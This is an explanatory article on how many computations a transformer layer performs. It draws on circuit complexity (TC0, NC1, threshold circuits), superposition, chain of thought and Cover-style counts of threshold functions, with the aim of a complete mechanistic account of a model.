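# How many computations does a transformer layer perform? Limits from circuit complexity and what they mean for a complete account of a model

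## What is being counted when we count a layer's computations?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on transformers, neural networks made of a stack of similar layers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what such a network does from its internal workings. Their most ambitious goal is a complete mechanistic account, a description that names every computation a model performs and suffices to derive its behaviour on a stated range of inputs. Its length depends on how many computations each layer performs. Some limits on that number come from circuit complexity, the branch of theoretical computer science that studies how many simple gates a task needs, and others come from counting how many functions a network's weights can select. But "the number of computations" has at least four meanings in this literature, and they can give quite different counts for the same layer.

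### Inside a transformer layer

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each token's position. Each layer updates these vectors in two steps. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write them as follows, leaving out a rescaling operation:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention (Attn) moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weights over other positions, takes a weighted sum of information from them, and adds the result to the position's vector. This lets the vector for "bank" pick up information from "river". The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms each position's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a weight matrix, adds a constant to each entry, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return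 the vector to its original size. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the layer's neurons. Attention and the MLP both add their results to the vector instead of replacing it, so information from earlier layers stays available to later ones.

Most theorems about counting computations cover only the MLP, in simplified form. They usually give the layer a single width d, its number of neurons or dimensions, whereas a real MLP typically has many more neurons than input dimensions. They also often assume a plain nonlinear function, whereas Llama 3 uses a gated variant and DeepSeek-V3 divides its MLPs into separate "experts". Applying the theorems to a real model means assuming that these differences do not matter much.

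The theorems also simplify what the network represents by considering only boolean features. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as the sentence being in French or the token being inside quotation marks. A boolean feature is either present (1) or absent (0). In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found it "quite challenging to create a satisfactory definition of a feature" and settled for three working definitions. The restriction to boolean features avoids part of this difficulty, because an input becomes a row of m bits and a computation becomes a truth table. But real features may well come in degrees, which this simplification ignores.

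### One neuron, one AND

Two idealised neurons appear throughout the theory. A threshold gate outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a fixed number, and 0 otherwise. A ReLU neuron adds a constant to its weighted sum and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 if it is not, so that ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Either one can compute the AND of two bits, the function that equals 1 only when both bits are 1. For the ReLU neuron the formula is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1):

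| x₁ | x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | x₁ AND x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A threshold gate gets the same answers by checking whether x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.5.

The obvious design for a layer therefore uses one neuron for each AND. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) calls this the naive solution. There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs among m features, so this design needs 499,500 neurons to compute the AND of every pair of 1,000 features. ANDs are useful because weighted sums of them give every other boolean function, though some functions need ANDs of more than two bits. For example, XOR, which equals 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1, is x₁ + x₂ − 2(x₁ AND x₂).

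### Superposition, sparsity and interference

A layer can hold more features than it has dimensions if the features share those dimensions. Researchers call this superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, illustrate it with three features in a plane. Give each feature a direction, 120 degrees from the other two:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

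The layer represents an input as the sum of the directions of the features present in it. A feature can be read back with a linear readout, which is a weighted sum of this vector's entries, with the entries of the feature's direction as the weights.

If only feature 1 is present, the vector is (1, 0) and the three readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two values of −0.5 are interference, the unwanted contribution of feature 1 to the readouts for features 2 and 3. A ReLU removes this interference, leaving 1, 0 and 0. If features 1 and 2 are both present, the readouts are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. A ReLU no longer restores the right values, but a cutoff at 0.25 still separates the present features from the absent one. If all three are present, their directions cancel and the vector is (0, 0), the same as for an input with no features, so no readout can tell those two inputs apart.

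So the scheme works only when few features are active at once. The sparsity k is the largest number of features active on any one input. In this example, k = 1 allows exact recovery with a ReLU, k = 2 requires a cutoff, and recovery fails at k = 3.

Small networks do learn such arrangements in training. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the networks kept only the two most important. As the features became rarer, the networks stored more of them in overlapping directions. It is less certain whether large language models do the same. The usual evidence is that single neurons respond to several unrelated things, but Barez and colleagues point out that this can happen without superposition. Researchers also disagree about sparsity. Adler and Shavit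 (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, treat it as an empirical reality in large models, while Hänni and colleagues think it is still an open question whether even a significant fraction of features are sparse.

Neurons that compute can overlap in much the same way, with one neuron contributing to many ANDs and each AND drawing on many neurons. Results about such layers use standard shorthand to describe how the necessary width grows. O(√m) means at most some constant times √m once m is large, and Ω(√m) means at least some constant times √m once m is large. A tilde, as in Õ(√m), means the bound also ignores factors that are powers of log m. Those factors can be large. One construction has a factor of (log m)⁸, which Shi and colleagues put at about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features, using base-2 logarithms.

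### Four different counts

One possible way to count a layer's computations is to count the different functions it could compute with different weights. *The capacity of feedforward neural networks* (Baldi and Vershynin, 2019) defines the capacity of an architecture as the base-2 logarithm of this number, which is also an upper limit on the number of bits that training can store in the weights. This count describes the architecture rather than a trained layer, which has fixed weights and computes only one of these functions.

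The other three counts concern a layer whose weights are fixed. A feature is readable if some readout recovers it from the layer's activations, the values its neurons take on a given input. The number of readable features depends on which readouts we allow and how much error we tolerate. Hänni and colleagues, for instance, require a weighted sum that comes within a small error ε of the right value on every permitted input. A feature is computed if the layer's weights produce it from other features. A workable test is whether a readout recovers the feature after the layer while no readout of the same kind recovers it before. A feature is used if later layers depend on it, which we can check only by altering the feature and observing the effect downstream.

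The four counts differ even for a layer with a single threshold gate. Suppose the layer's inputs are two bits, x₁ and x₂, and its gate outputs g = x₁ AND x₂. As in a transformer, the layer also passes on its inputs, so the next layer receives x₁, x₂ and g. If we leave out constant functions and count each function and its negation once, two bits have seven functions: x₁, x₂, AND, OR, XOR, "x₁ but not x₂" and "x₂ but not x₁". A readout here is a weighted sum plus a constant, and it must equal the feature exactly. We also assume that all later layers put zero weight on x₁ and x₂ and use only g.

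| Count | Number | Which functions |
|---|---|---|
| Repertoire | 6 | All except XOR, which no single threshold gate can compute |
| Readable | 7 | All; for example, OR is x₁ + x₂ − g and XOR is x₁ + x₂ − 2g |
| Computed | 5 | All except x₁ and x₂, which were readable before the layer |
| Used | 1 | AND |

These numbers depend on the conventions. Baldi and Vershynin would include constants and negations in the repertoire, which makes 14 functions, or a capacity of about 3.8 bits. If a readout may apply a cutoff to its weighted sum, it can read six of the seven functions directly from x₁ and x₂, before the gate acts. The number of computed features then falls from five to one, XOR.

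The difference between readable and used features matters most for a complete mechanistic account, because readable features are comparatively easy to find, but the used ones drive the model's behaviour. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random, untrained weights makes the AND of every pair of sparse input features readable. By the test above, the layer computes these ANDs, even though no later layer has to depend on any of them. The researchers suggest that this could explain a puzzling observation from 2024, that XORs of arbitrary pairs of concepts can be read from language models.

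Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, give a smaller example. Their network takes three numbers, i, j and k, and has three internal values: i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output depends only on i + j + k. A probe, a simple model trained to predict a property from activations, would recover i + j and k perfectly from the other two internal values, although neither affects the output. For this reason Sharkey and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, recommend using probes only to generate hypotheses, which researchers must then test by intervening on the network.

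In trained networks, the information a probe can decode also differs from the information the model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes recovered the count accurately from the positions that contain the objects, but overwriting the activations there did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, overwriting the activations at those positions changed the answer, although probes found little information about the count. The features a model uses are therefore not simply a subset of those a given probe can read. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares the features that weigh most in a probe with those that most affect a model's choice between "true" and "false", and finds only a weak overlap. Perturbing the features that mattered only to the probe changed the probe's output but not the model's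 behaviour.

When features are in superposition, the weights that connect one layer's features to the next layer's also overlap, which creates some accidental connections. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. They packed 100 features into 20 dimensions and trained the same small model from two random starting points. The useful connections were strong in both models, while the accidental ones were unrelated across the two. Accidental connections do affect a layer's activations, so a list of everything the weights produce would include them, even though removing them would not make the model worse. Olah et al. present their note as preliminary and are not sure that safety researchers can ignore such weights.

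Which count a researcher reports can depend on how they define "feature". Hänni and colleagues define a feature as any boolean function of the input. Barez and colleagues also require it to be causally relevant to what the model does, so a function the model computes but doesn't use is not a feature. Two researchers using different definitions could agree on every measurement of a layer and still report very different numbers of features.

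Much of the apparent disagreement in this field comes from mixing such counts. Shi and colleagues list seven different quantities that authors have discussed as capacity. Two results on computing ANDs are compatible because they concern different counts, though their bounds seem to conflict. Hänni and colleagues construct a layer of width Õ(√m) that makes all m(m − 1)/2 pairwise ANDs readable. Adler and Shavit prove that computing m′ ANDs takes Ω(√(m′ log m′)) neurons, given a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight. For m′ = m(m − 1)/2, this lower bound grows slightly faster than m, far above √m. The construction gives readable features in a single layer whose weights are fixed for a single task. The lower bound applies to an architecture whose weights could be set to compute any ordered list of m′ ANDs. There are so many such lists that specifying one takes a great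 many bits of weights. The bound sets no minimum width for a layer that only ever has to compute one particular list.

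## What do threshold circuits tell us about what a transformer can compute?

The bounds on ANDs cover only a single MLP, but other results in circuit complexity cover a whole transformer, including attention. They concern the problems a transformer can solve as its input grows longer. Under fairly mild assumptions, threshold circuits of constant depth can solve all of these problems too. A threshold circuit is a network of threshold gates with no loops. Its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output, and its size is the number of gates.

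### AC0, TC0 and NC1

A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a problem about texts of any length needs a family of circuits, one for each input length n. Complexity theorists sort problems by how large and how deep these circuits must be as n grows. The three classes that matter here all allow polynomial size, meaning at most about nᶜ gates for some constant c. They differ in their gates and their depth:

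| Class | Gates | Depth | Example problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | AND, OR and NOT, with any number of inputs | Constant | Does an "a" ever come directly before a "b"? |
| TC0 | Threshold gates, with any number of inputs | Constant | Are at least half of the bits 1? |
| NC1 | AND, OR and NOT, with at most two inputs | Proportional to log n | Is (0 AND NOT 1) OR (NOT 0 AND 1) true? |

The AC0 example uses one AND for each pair of neighbouring positions and a single OR over the results. An AND of n bits checks whether their sum is at least n, and an OR checks whether it is at least 1. Threshold gates can therefore compute both, so TC0 contains AC0.

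TC0 is also strictly larger than AC0, because a threshold circuit of depth 2 can compute parity (whether the number of 1s is odd) and no AC0 circuit family can. For each j from 1 to n, a gate Tⱼ outputs 1 if at least j of the n input bits are 1. A final gate then outputs 1 if T₁ − T₂ + T₃ − … is positive. With three 1s in the input, the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and with two it is 1 − 1 = 0.

The formula in the table comes from *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024). Another NC1 problem is to decide whether a list of n shuffles of five cups returns every cup to where it started. A circuit can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so 1,000 shuffles take ten rounds. NC1 contains TC0, and most theorists expect it to be larger. Formula evaluation and the cup problem are both NC1-complete, so if TC0 circuits could solve either one, TC0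 and NC1 would be the same class.

### Replacing each part of a transformer with a circuit

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that constant-depth threshold circuits can simulate a transformer with limited precision. The proof assumes that the number of layers stays fixed as the number of tokens, n, grows, and that each value the transformer computes, including the whole vector at a position, fits in c log n bits for some constant c. A vector of that size can store the address of another position but not the whole text.

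Most of the proof consists of lookup tables. A function of c log n bits has only 2^(c log n) = nᶜ possible inputs. A circuit can therefore have one AND gate for each possible input, which outputs 1 on that input only, and one OR gate for each output bit, wired to the ANDs for which that bit should be 1. With NOT gates at the bottom, this circuit has depth 3 and polynomial size, whatever the function is. Merrill and Sabharwal replace the transformer's parts as follows:

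1. A table turns each token and its position into a starting vector (depth 3).
2. For each pair of positions, a table computes how much attention one pays to the other, before normalisation (depth 3).
3. For each position, a circuit adds up these n weights (depth d⊕).
4. A table divides each weight by this total and multiplies the result by the other position's vector (depth 3).
5. A circuit adds up the n weighted vectors (depth d⊕).
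6. A table combines the outputs of the layer's attention heads, which run in parallel, with the position's old vector (depth 3). This table covers the MLP, the rescaling and the addition of the old vector.

The first step happens once and the other five happen in every layer, so the total depth is 3 + (9 + 2d⊕)L.

The symbol d⊕ stands for the depth of a circuit that adds n floating-point numbers. A lookup table would not work for this addition, because the n numbers together have far more than c log n bits. A floating-point number is an integer times a power of two, so Merrill and Sabharwal multiply all n numbers by the same large power of two, which turns them into integers. They add these integers exactly, using a known TC0 circuit, and then cut the total back to c log n bits. The value of d⊕ does not grow with n or L. Addition is the only step in the proof that needs threshold gates, since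 AND, OR and NOT gates suffice for the lookup tables. The simulation is in TC0 rather than AC0 because attention sums over the whole text.

Conversely, Merrill and Sabharwal construct a transformer with 2D layers that can evaluate any threshold circuit of depth D, provided the prompt contains a description of the circuit. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that transformers of constant depth solve exactly the problems in TC0 if their width may grow polynomially with n and their numbers have a logarithmic number of bits with a fixed binary point.

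### Uniformity and precision

A circuit family may have unrelated circuits for different input lengths, so it can "solve" an undecidable problem about the input length n by having the right answer built into each circuit. Theorists avoid this by requiring uniformity, which means that a simple program must be able to produce the circuits. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a program with O(log n) memory can write out their circuits. Chiang uses a stricter condition, under which a program must answer any question about the circuit's wiring in O(log n) time.

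Chiang also shows that transformers remain in TC0 even if each number has polynomially many bits instead of logarithmically many. The same is true with exact arithmetic for a simplified transformer that divides its attention equally among the highest-scoring positions.

The same limit has a version in logic. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, prove that for every such transformer there is a sentence of first-order logic with majority that gives the same answer on every input of every length. This logic has the usual "for all" and "there exists", plus a quantifier M meaning "for at least half of the positions". For example, this sentence is true of a string of a's followed by an equal number of b's:

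Mi. a(i) ∧ Mj. b(j) ∧ ¬∃k,ℓ. (a(k) ∧ b(ℓ) ∧ ℓ < k)

It requires at least half of the tokens to be a's, at least half to be b's, and no b to come before an a. The theorem also implies that a transformer's yes-or-no answer on any input equals one binary digit of the result of a single integer division, where simple logical formulas define the numbers from the input.

Real models store each value in a fixed number of bits, however long the text. Li and colleagues show that this lowers the limit to AC0 if the hardware rounds after every addition, because a rounded running total eventually stops growing. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, a total that goes up by 1 at a time gets stuck at 256, because 257 rounds back to 256. A fixed-precision transformer that rounds this way therefore cannot compute parity on arbitrarily long inputs, and this limit doesn't depend on any conjecture.

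Whether AC0 or TC0 better describes a real model depends on the input lengths that matter. In *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, Merrill and Sabharwal calculate how many tokens an attention head can spread its attention over evenly before the weights round to zero. The limit is about 2,000 tokens for an 8-bit format, 67 million for ordinary 16-bit numbers, and far more than any text contains for bfloat16. The TC0 idealisation therefore seems closer to practice for 16-bit attention weights, but it is less convincing for 8-bit weights or for totals that the hardware keeps in low precision.

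### Chain of thought and pause tokens

These results cover a single forward pass, in which the model reads its input and produces one token. The simulation fails when the model uses chain of thought, writing out intermediate steps and reading them back, because each new token can depend on all the earlier ones. Li and colleagues prove that with T steps of chain of thought, a constant-depth transformer can solve any problem that has Boolean circuits of size T, however deep those circuits are.

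In this construction, each new token is the value of one gate. The position's encoding stores the gate's type and the addresses of its two inputs. Attention fetches the two input values, the MLP computes the gate's output, and the model outputs the result as a token for later steps to use.

With a very short chain of thought, the problems a transformer can solve stay in the same circuit class. If the model writes only log n binary tokens, there are only n possible chains. A circuit in that class can try them all in parallel and keep the answer from the one the model would have written.

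Li and colleagues also trained small transformers to predict the final arrangement in the cup problem. Without chain of thought, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the same as guessing among five options. With chain of thought, the models learned the task well. These results fit the theory, but they show only what small models learned in training, and a model can fail to learn something that its architecture could express.

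Pause tokens are extra tokens without content, such as a row of dots, that give the model more positions to compute in before it answers. Unlike chain-of-thought tokens, they don't hold any results written by the model. A polynomial number of pause tokens only lengthens the input to the same L layers, so threshold circuits can still simulate the model and the problem remains in TC0. Pause tokens may still allow more parallel work within that limit. Li and colleagues use this difference between pause tokens and chain of thought to explain an earlier experiment, in which prompting a model to output dots instead of reasoning did no better than asking for the answer directly.

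### Limits that need no conjecture

The claim that a single forward pass can't solve the cup problem at every length assumes that TC0 and NC1 differ. Merrill and Sabharwal's claims about solving linear equations or planning likewise assume that TC0 differs from certain classes that contain it. A few limits hold without any such assumption, including the one on parity at fixed precision. Another, from Merrill and Sabharwal's paper on logic, is that no log-precision transformer can compute the permanent of every 0–1 matrix. The permanent is defined like the determinant but without the minus signs.

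*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves a limit on a single attention layer by treating it as a communication channel. The induction heads task is to find the previous occurrence of the current token and output the token that came after it. In the proof, Alice knows a string of N bits and Bob knows a number i between 1 and N. They jointly build an input of N pairs of tokens followed by a question mark. Alice's bits are the right-hand tokens. Bob supplies the left-hand tokens, with a question mark in pair i and a 0 in every other pair, so the correct output at the end is Alice's i-th bit.

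At the final position, attention's weighted sum of vectors and the sum of its weights can each be split into a part from Alice's tokens and a part from Bob's. Alice knows that the final token is a question mark, so she can calculate her part of each sum and send it to Bob, who adds his own and runs the rest of the layer. If the outputs of all the heads together have d entries of p bits each, her message is about d × p bits long. Bob's number could be anything from 1 to N, so the message has to determine all N of her bits, and d × p must be at least roughly N. A bigger MLP doesn't help, because it acts only after Bob has received the message.

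Two layers can do the task with only constant width and O(log n) bits of precision. The first layer copies each token's predecessor into that token's position, and the second attends to the most recent token whose predecessor matches the current token.

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) extend the communication argument to more layers in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*. Their task is to apply L functions, written out in the input, one after another. They prove that an L-layer transformer whose positions attend only to earlier ones needs a width that grows as some power of n, while L + 1 layers can do the task with an exponentially smaller width. The power shrinks as L grows, so the bound is weak for deep models.

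Of the results on whole transformers, the communication bound comes closest to giving a number of computations for a layer of a given size. In a layer of width 10,000 with 16-bit values, attention can carry roughly 160,000 bits into a position. The one-layer argument would therefore start to rule out some computations at around 320,000 tokens. Some current models accept inputs that long, but they have many layers. The bound also limits only the information that arrives from other positions, and the MLP can compute many features from that information.

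### How little is known about threshold circuits

To show that no constant-depth transformer can do some task, it would be enough to show that the task is outside TC0. Theorists can rarely do this. For circuits of depth 2, with one layer of threshold gates feeding a single output gate, Kane and Williams found an explicit function that needs at least about n^(5/2) wires, ignoring logarithmic factors. Since each gate in the first layer reads at most n inputs, the function also needs at least about n^(3/2) gates. *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM ◦ THR and THR ◦ THR* (Nag, 2026) raises the wire bound to nearly n³, but for a problem that comes from a very large complexity class and has no simple description. A simple counting argument shows that most functions need exponentially many gates, far more than anyone has proved for a particular function.

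At greater depths, the lower bounds on wires barely exceed the number of inputs. *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online catalogue of open problems, reports the best known bound for parity, which is that a threshold circuit of depth D needs about n^(1 + 2.41^(−D)) wires. Leaving out constant factors, a million inputs require 11 million wires at depth 2, 2.7 million at depth 3 and 1.002 million at depth 10. Any circuit that reads all its inputs already needs a million. Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation uses a depth of more than 10 for a single transformer layer, so even for one layer the bound adds almost nothing to that million.

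A known reason for this difficulty is the "natural proofs" barrier of Razborov and Rudich. Many lower-bound proofs identify an easily tested property that most functions have but functions with small circuits lack. TC0 appears able to compute pseudorandom functions, which cryptographers design so that no efficient test can tell them from random ones. A proof of this type against TC0 would provide such a test and so break those pseudorandom functions.

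Proving limits on ReLU networks is at least as hard as proving them for threshold circuits. When z and t are whole numbers, ReLU(z − t) − ReLU(z − t − 1) equals 1 if z exceeds t and 0 otherwise, so two ReLU neurons can replace a threshold gate. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) uses a construction of this kind to show that ReLU networks are at least as powerful as threshold circuits. A proof that polynomial-size ReLU networks of constant depth can't compute some yes-or-no function would therefore also show that TC0 circuits can't compute it.

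AI systems settled many old questions in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026, so the status of any open problem needs a date. *TC0 wires* listed the separation of TC0 from NC1 as open on 10 August. The theoretical computer science results in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which covers the company's results up to 7 October, don't include this separation. Neither do the breakthroughs that the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) described on 25 November in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, though they do include a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Aaronson expects a proof of P ≠ NP before long, and a separation of TC0 from NC1 might well come sooner.

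A recent result improves on a long-standing bound for ordinary circuits, which have two-input gates and no limit on depth. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model proved in November that checking whether all n items in a list are different takes more than a linear number of gates. Earlier bounds for problems of this kind were only linear. In *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, Go Check Yourself (2026) rebuilt the computer-checked proof and formalized the step that extends it to Boolean circuits. But an AC0 circuit can do this task by comparing all pairs at once, so the result doesn't help separate TC0 from NC1.

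Conjectures can also turn out to be false. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that 3SAT, a standard logic puzzle, takes exponential time in the worst case, and theorists had proved many results that assumed it. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* that OpenAI's models refuted it in October 2026. The refutation also removes the usual argument for the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture, which some limits on attention assume. Most theorists consider TC0 ≠ NC1 a safer assumption, but the limits on transformers that depend on it are still conditional.

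### What an enumerator can take from this

The simulation theorem provides a format for listing everything a model computes. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest using threshold circuits to write down the mechanisms that researchers extract from transformers. In their paper on logic, they speculate that sentences with majority quantifiers might be easier to interpret, because each part of a sentence is a condition on the input. Either format could express a complete mechanistic account of one forward pass.

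The fixed depth also narrows an enumerator's search. A forward pass has no loops, so if the number of consecutive steps a process needs grows without limit as the text gets longer, the model has to carry it out partly through the tokens it writes, where the enumerator can look for it.

We can't use the theorem to work out how many features a model computes. The proof replaces the MLP with a lookup table in step 6, so it works equally well for an MLP that computes ten features and one that computes ten billion. The table would also be very large for a real model. A vector of 4,096 entries with 16 bits each has 65,536 bits, so its table would have 2^65,536 rows, a number with nearly 20,000 digits. For a text of n = 1 million tokens, this is about n^3,300, which still counts as polynomial.

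The theorem is also asymptotic, but a real model has a maximum input length and so finitely many possible inputs. Any finite problem is in AC0, because a big enough circuit can store a table of all the answers. Even for a problem outside TC0, the limit may matter only at lengths nobody uses. In the cup problem, each layer could in principle double the number of shuffles a position has combined, so 20 layers would be enough for a million shuffles.

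Because the known lower bounds are weak, researchers also can't generally show that their description of a model's behaviour is close to the shortest. If they find a circuit of 500 gates that reproduces some behaviour, they know that 500 gates are enough, but in general they have no way to prove that 50 are too few. Counting arguments, such as the one behind Adler and Shavit's lower bound, can show that most tasks in a large collection are hard, but they don't identify any of the hard ones.

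## How many different functions could a layer of threshold gates be set to compute?

Counting arguments start from a layer's repertoire, the set of all functions it can compute with different weights. For threshold gates this set is finite. The weights can take infinitely many values, but a gate that reads n bits has only 2ⁿ possible inputs, so many settings of the weights produce the same truth table. (From here on, n is the number of inputs to a gate, not the length of a text.)

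### A single gate

A threshold function is a boolean function that one threshold gate can compute. The OEIS, an online encyclopedia of number sequences, lists the exact counts for up to nine inputs under the title *Number of threshold functions of n or fewer variables*. The first few are:

| Inputs | Boolean functions | Threshold functions | Cover's upper bound | Bits to name one threshold function |
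|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 14 | 14 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 256 | 104 | 128 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 1,882 | 3,882 | 10.9 |
| 5 | 4.3 billion | 94,572 | 412,736 | 16.5 |

A threshold gate with two inputs can compute every Boolean function of them except XOR and its negation, but a gate with five inputs can compute only about one function in 45,000.

The upper bounds come from Cover's function-counting theorem. Picture the 2ⁿ inputs as the corners of an n-dimensional cube. A threshold gate outputs 1 on one side of a hyperplane (a line for n = 2, a plane for n = 3) and 0 on the other, so we need to count the ways a hyperplane can label the corners. Cover's theorem does this for any p points in general position, meaning that no three lie on a line in the plane, no four lie on a plane in three dimensions, and so on. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, the number of labellings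 is

2 × [C(p − 1, 0) + C(p − 1, 1) + … + C(p − 1, n)]

*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) gives a short proof that adds the points one at a time. On the square, for example, a line can label the three corners 00, 01 and 10 in all 8 ways. When the corner 11 is added, a labelling becomes two if a line that produces it can pass through 11, because shifting that line slightly puts 11 on either side. This happens for six of the eight. In the other two, 01 and 10 have the same label and 00 has the opposite one, which forces 11 to have the same label as 01 and 10. The total is 6 × 2 + 2 = 14 labellings.

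In general, a hyperplane that must pass through a given point has one fewer degree of freedom. The number of labellings that double therefore equals the count for the same points in one fewer dimension, and repeating this step gives the formula. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, credits several earlier authors with the theorem, and Cover and Efron trace the geometry back to Steiner in 1826.

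For three or more inputs the formula gives only an upper bound, because the corners of a cube are not in general position. With three inputs, the four corners of each face lie on one plane, which reduces the count from 128 to 104. The bound is still good enough to show how the number of functions grows with n. Setting p = 2ⁿ, the largest term is C(2ⁿ − 1, n), which is less than (2ⁿ)ⁿ/n!, or 2^(n²)/n!. Adding the smaller terms and doubling still gives a total below 2^(n²) for two or more inputs. A gate with ten inputs can therefore compute fewer than 2^100 of the 2^1,024 boolean functions of ten bits.

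### How close the count comes to 2^(n²)

A simple argument gives a lower bound with about half the correct exponent. We can adjust the weights of any threshold function of n bits slightly, without changing the function, so that all 2ⁿ inputs have different weighted sums. If we then add another input bit, its weight shifts the threshold for the other n bits whenever the new bit is 1. We can choose that weight to put the threshold in any of 2ⁿ + 1 positions: below all the sums, between two neighboring sums, or above them all. Each function of n bits therefore extends to at least 2ⁿ + 1 functions of n + 1 bits. Multiplying these factors as we add bits one at a time gives at least 2^(n(n − 1)/2) threshold functions of n bits.

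Zuev raised the exponent to n², apart from a correction that becomes small relative to n² as n grows. The proof uses the geometry of the space of possible weights, which Anthony (2026) describes in *Chamber geometry and specification numbers of Boolean threshold functions*. A gate is a point in this space whose coordinates are its n weights and its threshold. Each input x defines a hyperplane, made up of the gates whose weighted sum on x equals the threshold. Crossing it flips the output on x and on no other input. The 2ⁿ hyperplanes cut the space into regions, one for each threshold function.

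We can bound the number of regions from below by counting the points where hyperplanes cross. After slicing the space to remove one dimension, n hyperplanes typically meet in a point. If no other hyperplane passes through that point, a different choice of n hyperplanes gives a different point, and there are at least as many regions as points. For the count to reach about C(2ⁿ − 1, n), nearly all choices of n hyperplanes would have to meet this condition. Zuev used a result of Odlyzko's that guarantees this for slightly fewer than n hyperplanes, which is where the correction comes from. The correction is about 10n²/ln n, which is larger than n² itself until n passes 22,000, so Zuev's bound in this form is uninformative for smaller gates and useful only in the limit of large n.

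Xie (2026), in *Boolean threshold functions, neuron capacity, and memory retrieval*, proves that nearly all choices of n hyperplanes are well behaved. The number of bits needed to name a threshold function is then

n² − log₂(n!) + 1

plus an error that vanishes very quickly for large n. Xie also records that ChatGPT found a proof of a weaker version of this result. At nine inputs the formula is still well off, giving 63.5 bits when the exact count gives 57.0. For a gate with 4,096 inputs it gives about 16.7 million bits.

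That is an enormous number for a gate with 4,097 adjustable values. The n² bits, about 16.7 million, measure how many different ways the gate's boundary can pass among all 2ⁿ corners, not how many arbitrary answers the gate can memorise. Anthony notes that the largest set of inputs on which a gate can be set to give every possible combination of answers has only n + 1 members. Cover found that a gate can fit about two inputs per weight if the inputs and their labels are random. Xie shows that about 2n well-chosen examples are enough, on average, to single out a threshold function from all the others. Naming one input takes n bits, so a list of such examples takes about 2n² bits, the same order as the logarithm of the number of functions the gate can compute.

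### From one gate to a layer and a network

Each gate in a layer can be set independently, so the number of functions the layer can compute is the product of the numbers for its gates, and its capacity, in the sense of Baldi and Vershynin, is the sum of the gates' capacities. Two gates that read the same two bits can compute 14 × 14 = 196 different pairs of functions, which gives a capacity of 7.6 bits. A layer of d gates with n inputs each has a capacity of about dn² bits, or d³ if the layer has as many inputs as gates.

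In a network, the later layers see only what the earlier ones pass on. For layer sizes n₁, n₂, …, n_L, where n₁ is the number of inputs, Baldi and Vershynin prove that the capacity is, up to a constant factor,

the sum, for k from 1 to L − 1, of min(n₁, …, n_k) × n_k × n_(k+1)

The proof assumes mild conditions on the layer sizes. Consider a network shaped like a transformer's MLP, with 1,000 inputs, 4,000 hidden gates and 1,000 output gates. The hidden gates contribute 1,000 × 1,000 × 4,000 = 4 billion bits. A gate that can receive any combination of 4,000 bits has a capacity of about 4,000² = 16 million bits, but 1,000 input bits can put the hidden layer into at most 2^1,000 states, which limits each output gate to about 1,000 × 4,000 = 4 million bits. The output gates together contribute another 4 billion bits, for a total of 8 billion.

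By the same formula, deep networks can compute fewer functions than shallow ones with the same number of neurons, so any advantage of depth must come from something else. If we divide N neurons evenly among L layers, the capacity is about N³/L².

Better inputs, however, greatly increase the number of functions a gate can be set to compute. Baldi and Vershynin report that a gate whose weighted sum may include products of two inputs has a capacity of about n³/2 bits. The product of two bits is their AND, so for n = 1,000, a layer that makes all pairwise ANDs readable would raise the next gate's capacity from about 1 million bits to 500 million.

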